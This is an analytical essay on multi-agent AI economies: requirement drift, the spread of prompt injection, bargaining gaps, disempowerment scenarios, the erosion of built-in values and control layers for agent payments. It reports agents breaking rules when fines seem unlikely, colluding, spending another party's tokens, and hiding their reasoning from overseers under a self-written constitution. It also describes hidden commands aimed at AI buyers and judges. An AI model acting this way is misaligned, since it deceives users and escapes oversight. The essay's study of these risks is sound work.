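When an agent hires another agent, which hires a third, the user's requirements can get lost along the way. A traveller who uses a wheelchair might ask her agent for a room with a step-free shower. Her agent asks a booking agent for an accessible room, and the booking agent asks a third agent for a hotel with a lift. Each request is a fair summary of the one before, yet she arrives at a hotel where she can't wash. If each handover preserves everything that matters 95% of the time, five in a row do so 77% of the time and ten do so 60% of the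 time.

Huang and colleagues list this drift as a type of failure, along with agents that distort a report for their own benefit and mislead everyone further down the chain. They also found that agents with fixed roles tended to carry on when they should have asked a question. Agents followed clear instructions well and adapted to very vague ones, but coped worst with moderately ambiguous tasks, where the instructions were only partial. The traveller's own agent could catch many such errors by comparing the final booking with her original request, if the hotel describes its showers.

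Prompt injection can also spread along such a chain if an agent copies a disguised command from a web page into its report and the next agent follows it. The growth threshold for self-copying agents applies here too. If each affected agent writes to 20 others and 4% of them follow the instruction and pass it on, each affects 0.8 new agents on average and the injection dies out. At 6%, the average is 1.2 and the injection spreads. Sharing a model again increases the risk, because text that works on one copy will probably work on many.

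Some newer models resist disguised commands well, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Microsoft's simulated market. Messages that look like ordinary requests from a colleague are harder to resist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited each other by openly asking for help.

### Who gets the better bargain?

Most of the losses in an agent economy could be too small for anyone to report. In two of its four office markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each of the 69 participants an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One participant's agent sold the same folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

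That was an extreme case. Across 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also showed them what they had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance, so a survey this small could have missed a real preference. But people in an ordinary market would find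 it even harder to notice a loss, because they never see what another agent would have achieved.

Nor could participants make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. (Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that prompting does affect how well agents perform.)

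Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that its more powerful model bargains better. Independent researchers had already found something similar. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

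In one comparison, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. When both sides had the strong model, the average price was about $1.42 million, so expensive homes dominate the results. Compared with that average, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. Sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their prices. For example, if a seller pays $70 for something that normally sells for $100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit from $30 to $16.

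Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with haggling. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases. Some buying agents revealed a generous budget when asked, and sellers then quoted prices above the list price. Others accepted any offer within their budget, so the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. All these models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, but the gap between users will persist as long as some have better agents than others.

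Whether the gap widens depends partly on what a good agent costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep agents cheap. But if more computing power makes an agent bargain better, people will pay more for one when the stakes are high. They also distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform provides for use on its own site. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and well informed about the platform, but it may steer its user towards whatever the platform wants to sell.

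### High-frequency negotiation

Computing power matters most in *high-frequency negotiation*, in which agents exchange offers much faster than people could and bargain with many parties at once. Shahidi and colleagues explain that people usually want to finish negotiating because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited mainly by its computing budget, so it can start earlier and hold out for longer. In their example, an agent starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

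Agents bargaining against each other could end up in an arms race. Suppose a tenant's agent can spend an extra $5 on computing and get $20 off the rent, but only if the landlord's agent doesn't do the same. The tenant would gain $15. If only the landlord's agent spends the $5, the tenant loses $20. If both spend it, the rent stays the same and each side loses $5. Each side does better by spending whatever the other does, so both spend, and only the seller of the computing gains.

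Bargaining with many parties can also create false demand. Suppose 1,000 tenants each want one of 1,000 flats, and every tenant's agent contacts 200 landlords. Each landlord receives 200 enquiries on average. If the landlords' agents mistake this for a rush of tenants, they raise the rent, then cut it when nearly all the enquiries disappear. Nobody has observed this among rental agents, but Shahidi and colleagues cite a similar problem in hiring, where AI-written applications can swamp employers. A small charge for each enquiry would discourage agents from sending unnecessary ones.

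### The production web

Even if every bargain is fair, the economy as a whole could come to serve people less. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how this might happen in a story about a group of companies he calls the production web. It rests on five premises:

1. Companies let software take over management because it decides faster and more profitably, and companies that refuse fall behind.
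2. The automated companies increasingly deal with each other. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else.
3. Their software pursues what its training rewarded, which was productive business and not human well-being.
4. Banks and regulators can't keep up. The companies supply plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm.
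5. By the time people recognise the danger, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and machines don't.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate and keep pace, but countries with loose rules attract the companies and stricter countries have to follow. Every version ends the same way because competition leads to that outcome no matter who takes each step. If he is right, correcting or shutting down one company's agents achieves little, since another company takes its place. He wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual agents.

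The first premise is plausible as a forecast, but the AI managers tried so far are poor evidence for it. Luna's shop in San Francisco was losing money, so copying it would not have given a company a competitive advantage. The second premise is further from being realized, since agents on Base have settled only about $1 million with each other. The third has better support, because selection acts on whatever an owner measures, as it did in the arithmetic market that produced silent calculators.

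The fourth has turned out to be partly wrong. Critch expected digital currencies to leave regulators without a paper trail, but x402 payments leave a public record on blockchains. That record doesn't show who was behind each payment, so regulators would still have to find that out.

The fifth premise is the hardest to accept. When food or water runs short, its price rises, and a company can profit by supplying more. An agent that worked faithfully for shareholders would also have no reason to poison the air they breathe. The story therefore still has to explain why people's wishes no longer count. Perhaps most people no longer have any money, or perhaps boards stop reviewing their software's decisions because every review loses them business, even though they would all prefer to slow down together.

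### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a more general argument that doesn't require hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Its first premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second premise is that AI will gradually do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply. The third is that institutions will then respond less to people because they can do without them. The paper also argues that losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people who have lost their income have less political influence, and so less chance of passing laws that would restore their income. This process could end with people permanently losing control over their future.

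*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford basic necessities.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the third premise by comparing AI with oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. The paper overstates the effect when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens have long received subsidies and public-sector jobs, but they have little say in how the country is run. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. The comparison suggests that countries need strong institutions before AI replaces most workers.

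The second premise is the most uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still depended on people for some essential tasks, those people could demand a great deal in return.

### Don't people own the companies?

If people own the automated companies, they keep the profits and can replace software that wastes money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal form for companies run by AI, says that a human owner would not naturally let an AI spend the company's assets on its whims. This is a good reply to the production web scenario as long as owners understand what their companies are doing.

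It is a weaker reply to gradual disempowerment, because most people own few shares. Imagine an economy of 100 people who all earn the same wage, in which ten people own 90% of the shares and the other 90 own the rest. AI doubles the output but replaces most of the work:

| Units of goods | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Paid as wages | 60 | 20 |
| Paid as profits | 40 | 180 |
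| Received by the ten main owners | 42 | 164 |
| Received by the other 90 people | 58 | 36 |

Nine out of ten people could become poorer even if people still own everything. The owners may also live in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a scenario in which Britain uses AI owned in the United States or China, so the profits leave Britain as licence fees.

### Don't companies need customers?

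Companies that replace their workers may also lose their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that this risk won't deter them, because each company bears only a small part of the loss.

A simplified example shows how companies can each have a reason to replace workers even though all of them lose when they all do it. Ten companies share a market equally. By replacing one worker, a company saves $20,000 a year. The worker then spends $30,000 a year less, which reduces each company's profit by $3,000. The company that replaced the worker is still $17,000 better off. If all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. With 100 companies, each bears only $300 of the loss from one dismissal, so the incentive to replace workers is stronger. A monopoly would keep the worker, because it would bear the full $30,000 loss to save $20,000.

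Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation solves the problem in their model, because it makes each company pay for the harm it does to others. In the example, that harm is $27,000, and having to pay for it is more than enough to make the dismissal unprofitable. They find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income solves the problem. The model applies only if workers lose jobs faster than the economy can create new ones.

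This trap and the production web can't both be complete accounts, because companies in the trap suffer when people stop buying, while those in the production web do well by selling to each other. They could do so for a long time, with mines selling to factories that make mining machines, but human owners would eventually want something they could use. Production without human customers therefore requires software that pursues growth for its own sake and owners who can't or won't stop it.

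### Can't governments tax and regulate?

A government could tax the companies and share out the money. In the table, a transfer of 22 units would restore the other 90 people to their previous income and still leave the owners with 142. But the money would be hard to collect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers pay payroll tax only on human wages, so each replaced worker reduces both the employer's tax bill and the government's revenue.

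Taxing AI profits may not raise enough money at first. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopolist's profits from AI grow slowly, and taxing them can't fully compensate the people who lose from AI until it becomes productive enough. But *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should act early, before they lose their reason to care about voters. If both are right, governments will have lost the will to compensate people by the time AI profits can pay for it.

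Governments could raise early revenue from other sources. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests a consumption tax on AI services. It would replace some of the lost payroll tax, and a government could collect it from foreign sellers at the point of sale. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* also considers taxing workers whose labour AI makes more valuable. That would be enough only if those workers gain at least as much as the other workers lose.

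Taxation and regulation are therefore better replies than ownership or demand, but they work only if governments use them. Critch's version with competing countries is a serious objection, because companies may leave a country that taxes AI heavily. A tax on sales to residents is harder to escape than a tax on profits, since a company can't move its customers abroad.

### The gains from cheaper dealing

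Agents could also bring large benefits, which have to be weighed against these dangers. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist partly because using markets is costly. Buyers have to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do much of this work very cheaply.

Many people would gain most where they now bargain at a disadvantage. Somebody who buys a home once in ten years faces professionals who sell homes every week, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions could close much of that gap in experience. Agents could also choose better phone contracts for people who misjudge how much they will use their phones, a mistake that phone companies now profit from. If buyers became harder to mislead, companies would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to advertise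 them. Some purchases would become worthwhile for the first time, because finding the right part and a plumber to fit it would no longer take an afternoon.

By making negotiation easier, agents also make better market rules practical. The deferred acceptance algorithm, published in 1962, matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It requires complete rankings, which few people have the patience to write but an agent could draw up after a conversation.

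Shahidi and colleagues don't claim these gains are certain. One of them works for Amazon, which has an interest in how people shop. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but this largely failed to happen. Companies may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, or use what agents reveal about their owners to charge each customer as much as possible. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on people's welfare as a question for research.

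In the office market, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, which hints at its benefits. But Anthropic did not run a market where people bargained for themselves, so although Celine's weaker agent got her $27 less for the bike than the stronger one did, nobody knows whether she would have done better on her own, or would have bothered to sell it at all.

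## Would values built into agents survive competition?

Built-in values are likely to survive competition where they cost an agent's owner little, or where people reliably give more business to agents that have them. Elsewhere, owners gain by removing them, and how easily they can do so depends on where the values are stored.

### Training, instructions and outside rules

A selling agent might never invent customer reviews because its developer trained the model to be honest, or because its operator wrote "never invent a review" in its instructions. Either way, the agent has an *embedded value*, a disposition put into it by training or standing instructions and meant to hold when nobody is watching. A marketplace that deletes invented reviews gets a similar result without relying on the agent's honesty.

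| Source of the restraint | Who can change it | What a successor inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or anyone who retrains a model with published weights | An exact copy, as long as it runs on the same model |
| Operator's instructions | The operator | The same words, unless somebody rewrites them |
| Rule enforced from outside | The marketplace, payment company or government | Nothing, but the rule still applies if it trades in the same place |

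An operator can quickly delete an instruction to be honest from an agent's prompt, so values written there are at risk every time the operator edits the prompt to improve sales. Honesty trained into a model is harder to remove, but the operator can switch to a less honest model. The survival of trained values therefore depends on which models operators choose.

### The cost of a scruple

Suppose a lie about a product earns the seller an extra *g* dollars. The buyer discovers the lie with probability *d*, and the seller then loses future business worth *V*. Lying costs *dV* on average, so honesty pays if

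$$d > \frac{g}{V}$$

An established agent with $100 of future business at stake does better to be honest than to tell a lie worth $2 if buyers catch more than 2% of lies. For honesty to be the better choice for a disposable agent with only $10 at stake, buyers must catch more than 20% of lies. If an agent can replace its name for less than $2, lying is more profitable even if buyers catch every lie.

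Built-in honesty changes an agent's behaviour only where lying would be profitable. If buyers catch 5% of lies, the established agent would lose $3 on average by lying, so its honesty costs nothing. The disposable agent would gain $1.50 on average, so it gives up that much per sale by being honest, and an owner who compares profits will tend to replace it. The owner has less reason to replace it if buyers blame the firm for its agents' lies, because a firm can have a lot of future business to lose even if each of its agents lasts a week.

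Some agents seem to make this calculation themselves when they have the figures. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. The instructions said that a state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Ten of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time.

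The researchers then added to the scenario that an audit was unlikely to catch the company and that the fine was $2,400. The company would save the same amount by breaking the rule, so it would gain on average if there was any chance of escaping the fine. Compliance fell in seven models, with the largest drop in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 34%. The other five still complied every time.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres in which a fine for late pickup made more parents late, because they treated it as a price. For the five steady models, the regulation worked more like a value. But pressure from managers and employees caused large failures across all twelve models, and developers' descriptions of their training didn't predict which models would comply, so an operator has to test for compliance. Reading the agents' stated reasoning would also help, since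 the agents mentioned the rule in their explanations for 96% of over 6,000 violations.

### Values that wear off

A value can also fade through experience, without anyone deciding to remove it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding each agent's past decisions and rewards to its prompt. The models didn't change, so the agents could learn only from this history.

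In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on maths problems. One training method, DPO, gave it pairs of better and worse answers. The other, GRPO, rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for using the tool. The model then worked through up to five easy problems, where it could save money by skipping the tool, before attempting hard ones.

| Version of the model | Used the tool, with no easy problems first and with five | Hard problems solved, with no easy problems first and with five |
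|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Trained with DPO | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

The trained versions started ahead of the original and finished slightly behind it. But using a tool is a work habit, not a moral value, and skipping it on easy problems was sensible.

A second experiment tested values closer to those that matter in a market. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. Otherwise it shrank by 20%. The capital of those who stayed out did not change in either case. When four colluders were enough, 77% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57% of those trained against collusion with DPO and 36% of those trained against it with GRPO.

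Collusion then increased over the rounds if two or four colluders were enough. If it took six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The odds of finding enough partners help to explain the difference. If each of the other seven agents colludes with a probability of 36%, a colluder finds at least the three partners needed for a group of four about half the time, but finds at least five only 6% of the time. Whether experience weakened or reinforced the trained value therefore depended on whether breaking it was rewarded.

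Han and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits of alignment erode rapidly is too general even for their own results. In a third experiment, agents had to push a shared number up or down over six rounds of bargaining. Those trained with DPO mostly kept to their roles, while the untrained ones increasingly abandoned theirs. The trained models were also small, so the conclusion may not apply to larger ones. An operator can undo this kind of erosion by deleting the agent's history, though the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned. Deleting the history doesn't help if the developer has retrained the model itself on customers' choices, as El and Zou did with their sales models.

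A learned value lasts longer when more experience supports it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that follows a rule of conduct about as often as people have rewarded it for doing so. Suppose the agent remembers 100 conflicts between its task and the rule, and people rewarded it for following the rule in 80 of them. It then follows the rule 80% of the time. If its operator moves it to an environment that rewards only the task, 60 more conflicts bring this down to 50%. If it had started with 1,000 remembered conflicts in the same proportion, the same drop would take 600.

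Violations increase well before that point. After 30 conflicts, the first agent breaks the rule 38% of the time, up from 20%. Compliance falls faster if the agent remembers only the last 50 conflicts. It then drops below half after 19 conflicts, and 50 erase the rule completely.

A developer can instead build in a prohibition that no experience can change. Brennan and colleagues find that this can be worthwhile when a single violation could end a deployment. But an agent can't unlearn a mistaken prohibition. An agent built never to buy from foreign sellers, for example, would keep rejecting their good offers for as long as it ran.

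### Helping people as insurance

Selection can preserve a value that loses money most of the time. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All copies of an agent face the same conditions. Suppose each copy that takes the rewarded action produces two new ones and the rest produce none.

If all copies always do the task, their number doubles every generation until the first generation that rewards following the rule, when they all disappear. They have an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. If a fifth of the copies follow the rule, those copies survive the generations that eliminate the rest. The population then grows by a factor of 1.6 in most generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the others, so in the long run it grows by about 21% per generation.

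Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply this reasoning to AI that helps people. They call agents that inherit the same behaviour a lineage. These agents typically share a model and infrastructure. In a normal generation, a helpful agent gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have spent copying itself. But each generation also has a probability *p* of a disaster that hits the whole lineage, such as a security flaw in the shared model. People then restore helpful agents with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people direct their help.

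If agents can't restore themselves and people don't reward them at other times, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1}$$

A negative result means no helpfulness, and a result above 1 means complete helpfulness. The first term is the value of the insurance, which increases with the risk of disaster and decreases with the cost of helping. The second term accounts for selfish agents that people restore by mistake.

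With a 2% risk of disaster and a 10% penalty for helping, selection favours helping 20% of the time if people never make a mistake. At 95% accuracy this falls to about 15%, and below about 86% it falls to zero. General prosperity doesn't strengthen selection for helping, because if useful agents make people richer and people then buy more computing for every agent, selfish lineages gain as much as helpful ones without the penalty.

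The result depends on agents needing people to restore them. With the same figures, helpfulness disappears even at perfect accuracy once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people could. A self-funding agent that kept its own backups on several hosts might easily exceed that level.

It also depends on copies acting independently, so that some help while others don't, but copies of one model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out the opposite extreme, in which all copies in a lineage always act the same way. By their formula, with the same figures, people would then need to be about 99.4% accurate for selection to favour helpfulness.

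Nobody knows how often such disasters would happen. People may also stop checking which agents were helpful, because checking takes effort and they can benefit from other people's checks without doing their own. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, and in only 2.4% did selection favour enough helpfulness for people to survive as AI became ever more abundant. Because the values were guesses, this figure is not the probability that people would survive, but it shows that many things have to go right for them to do so.

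Regular rewards work better than rescue after rare disasters. If people also give extra resources to the agents they judge helpful, selection favours complete helpfulness when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. Here *s* is the accuracy of people's judgements, *B* is the reward and *c* is what an agent gives up by helping, with *B* and *c* measured as fractions of its normal resources for making copies. If people judge correctly 90% of the time and helping uses 10% of those resources, a reward of 12.5% is enough. For web agents, everyday customers who leave bad sellers therefore matter more than whoever rebuilds agents after a crash.

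Punishment is less reliable. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of agents, helping reduces an agent's copies by 10%, and faking helpfulness reduces them by 15%. Selection favours real helpfulness if agents judged selfish lose between about 12% and 56% of their copies. Heavier penalties favour faking, because evaluators mistakenly punish some helpful agents but not successful fakers.

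The effect of punishment also fades once punishment stops. Suppose a fully helpful lineage produces 5% fewer copies per generation than a selfish one, and people restore agents whether or not they help. After 50 generations, the helpful lineage's size relative to the selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value.

### A constitution for every child

Sigil Wen's Conway automatons have a written constitution that they pass on to their offspring. According to COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, the constitution's first law forbids harm, the second requires an agent to earn its living by honest work, and the third lets it hide its reasoning and strategy from people it doesn't trust. The software prevents agents from editing the constitution.

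A protected file keeps its wording when an agent is copied, but the agent can edit most of the code around it. COAI Research points out that this includes the system that enforces the protection, and that an agent could also leave the file unchanged and reinterpret words such as "harm". The third law could help an agent resist a disguised command on a web page, but it could also give the agent an excuse to avoid inspection.

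The threat of bankruptcy makes this worse. COAI Research argues that an agent desperate for money is especially likely to break its rules. One reason, under the cost-of-scruple model, is that an agent that can't pay tomorrow's bill has almost no future business to lose, so a lie that keeps it running another day is worth the risk. COAI Research reports no test of how the automatons behave when they face bankruptcy, and thinks current ones probably can't do serious harm.

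Even perfect inheritance wouldn't protect the constitution from competition. The code is public, so anyone can delete the three laws and start a new line of agents. If those agents earn more and have more offspring, the constitution will become rarer even if no agent breaks it.

### Agents that obey the law

Legal scholars have proposed using a much larger set of ready-made rules, human laws. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey them. It focuses mainly on agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and so could also commit crimes and other legal wrongs. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), says that agents with government power should obey the law "even when instructed not to", which puts the law above the principal's wishes.

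This proposal has the advantage that laws are public and legislatures can correct them, whereas a company can change a model's values without asking anyone. But a developer who adopts it alone may lose customers who want an agent that bends the rules. Legally requiring every developer to adopt it would remove much of this disadvantage, provided customers couldn't easily get an agent that the requirement didn't cover.

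The law also permits a lot of harmful behaviour. The GPT-4 agents that kept prices high without exchanging messages made no agreement that a prosecutor could cite, so a law-following agent might do the same. It is also not enough to tell an agent what the law is, as the purchasing experiment showed.

Some laws are outdated, trivial or in conflict with those of another country. A reply in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, a post in an online series about AI that follows the law, says that agents need to follow only a defined set of rules, because following every law would be hard and unnecessary. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the set. A critic in the same discussion argues that laws should be compared with other ways of telling an AI what people want, because it isn't enough to show that some laws are better than nothing.

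O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached a consensus. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side is workable, because the law already imposes duties on some entities that are not full legal persons. She doubts whether developers can build lasting obedience to the law into AI systems.

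### Whose values?

Different people would build different values into agents. A developer may want an agent that never embarrasses the company, an operator may want one that sells, and a customer may want one that tells the truth about the goods. Customers also differ. In Anthropic's office market, some employees wanted their agents to bargain hard, and there is no obvious reason for every agent to haggle in the same way.

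Variety in agents' rules is useful where a rule might wrongly exclude people. Suppose all buying agents use the same test of a seller's honesty, and it wrongly rejects one honest seller in ten. Those sellers have no customers. If the agents are instead divided among three tests with the same error rate and unrelated errors, only one honest seller in a thousand fails all three.

Variety in agents' values is dangerous where one willing agent is enough to do the damage. If each of 100 agents has a 90% chance of refusing to help with a fraud, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is less than one in 30,000, so a criminal who asks them all will almost certainly find help. Shared values would work much better here, as long as they are the right ones and operators can't easily remove them.

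This favours a short list of shared prohibitions, such as bans on fraud and breaking into computers, with room for variety in everything else. A short list limits the power of the people who write it and the damage from their mistakes. It would still put honest developers at a disadvantage if their competitors could ignore it, so somebody outside the agents would have to enforce it.

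## What controls can replace a person's approval?

A person who approves purchases keeps to the budget, considers whether the seller is trustworthy, notices when goods don't arrive and stops if something looks odd. No single mechanism does all of this, so designers split the work among *control layers*, which are technical or institutional limits on agents that work without case-by-case human approval.

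*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining many layers of controls because each will sometimes fail. As with groups of agents, the benefit shrinks if the layers share a model and make the same mistakes. Many of the recommended measures are still only proposals, as the table shows.

| Layer | Failure it addresses | Who has to run it | Status in late 2026 |
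|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and mandates | An agent overspends | Card and wallet providers | In use |
| Verified identity | A cheat returns under a new name | Payment networks, marketplaces or governments | Pilots and draft standards |
| Escrow, deposits and disputes | A seller doesn't deliver, or an agent does damage | Payment companies and independent judges | Escrow and card disputes in use, agent deposits proposed |
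| Market rules | Crashes, spam and unequal bargaining | Marketplace operators | Mostly proposed |
| Barriers and agent currencies | A crash among agents spreads to people | Currency issuers and regulators | Proposed |
| Limits on copying and computing | Unwanted agents multiply | Hosting companies and model providers | Proposed, with some accidental barriers |

### Spending limits and mandates

A spending limit works best where the agent can't change it. If the limit is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as to spend no more than $50 a day, the agent can misread it or a seller can persuade the agent to ignore it. A card or wallet provider can enforce the limit by declining any payment that exceeds it. In August 2026 the financial technology company Mercury launched cards for agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), so a firm no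 longer has to give its agent a person's card. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* notes that Visa requires companies offering payments by agents to register, enforce limits that match the user's instructions and keep records.

These limits take little effort to set, but somebody has to set them. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how his coding agent got stuck reviewing the same data repeatedly while he was travelling. His OpenAI account automatically added $5 of credit whenever it ran out, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never set a cap. He lost just under $500 and got no refund. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports a similar case at the software company Maxio. Employees there had spending limits and had to ask for more, but the chief executive had in effect exempted himself by letting his account top up automatically,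 $1,000 at a time.

Owners also need to be able to withdraw permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends making authorisation revocable and adjusting it to the agent's behaviour. A provider could, for example, lower an agent's limit when it starts buying from unfamiliar sellers.

A spending limit doesn't ensure that an agent buys the right things. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorizing an agent to spend money does not authorize it to exercise judgment. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a traveller who allows $3,000 for a holiday and ends up with a nonrefundable fare and insurance she never agreed to. The protocol records the terms an agent accepts and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves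 them. The approval step works only if it holds few purchases, because people ignore warnings that come too often (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

Purchases that are each acceptable can also add up to something the owner would have refused. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* warns that ten permitted purchases might leave a company dependent on one supplier or bound by overlapping contracts. An agent with a $500 budget could take out a two-year subscription at $40 a month. The first payment is within the budget, but the commitment totals $960.

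A cap also covers only one wallet, so an agent may still spend from another. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that an agent without funds of its own used someone else's test tokens.

A second AI is not yet a dependable substitute for a person's approval. When Wall Street Journal journalists faked a board resolution, both the agent running their office shop and its AI supervisor accepted it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

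### Identity

Chan and colleagues describe identity binding as verifying who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only in a dispute, much as the police can look up the name behind a number plate.

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a verified owner before it enters a market, and any agent it creates to have one too. This would stop owners from escaping a bad record by opening a new wallet. Payment companies have started to build parts of such a system. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies are developing a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising agents that shop for users. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards,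 is working on ways for an agent to show that it acts for a particular user within set limits.

A buyer who knows who owns an agent still doesn't know whether the agent is any good. An auditor could certify, for example, that it deletes confidential data after use, but certificates have been unreliable on the web before. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites and often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Certificates that are easy to buy appeal most to firms that couldn't earn trust otherwise, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

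Identity checks also reduce privacy. They can discourage whistleblowers, and criminals could learn from a leak which agents are worth attacking. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. With such a proof, the agent that bought the folding bike could have shown that it had enough money without disclosing its owner's $100 ceiling.

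### Deposits and disputes

Escrow protects a buyer whose goods never arrive, but the damage an agent does may exceed the price of the goods. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an agent pay a deposit into escrow before taking on a high-risk job. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or an insurance pool.

The deposit has to be far larger than the profit from cheating if the overseer misses most cheats. Suppose a seller can gain $2 by cheating on a job, and the overseer catches 10% of cheats but also wrongly convicts 1% of honest sellers. Cheating raises the risk of losing the deposit by nine percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed $2 ÷ 0.09, or about $22. An honest seller then loses an average of 22 cents per job to wrong verdicts. A seller with $500 available for deposits can have only 22 jobs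 open at a time, a limit that affects newcomers more than established firms.

The overseer's judgement is the weak point. Ordinary contract software can't judge quality, so Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI judge that passes or fails the work. A dishonest seller could then hide commands for the judge in its product, much as sellers in Microsoft's simulated market hid commands for buyers.

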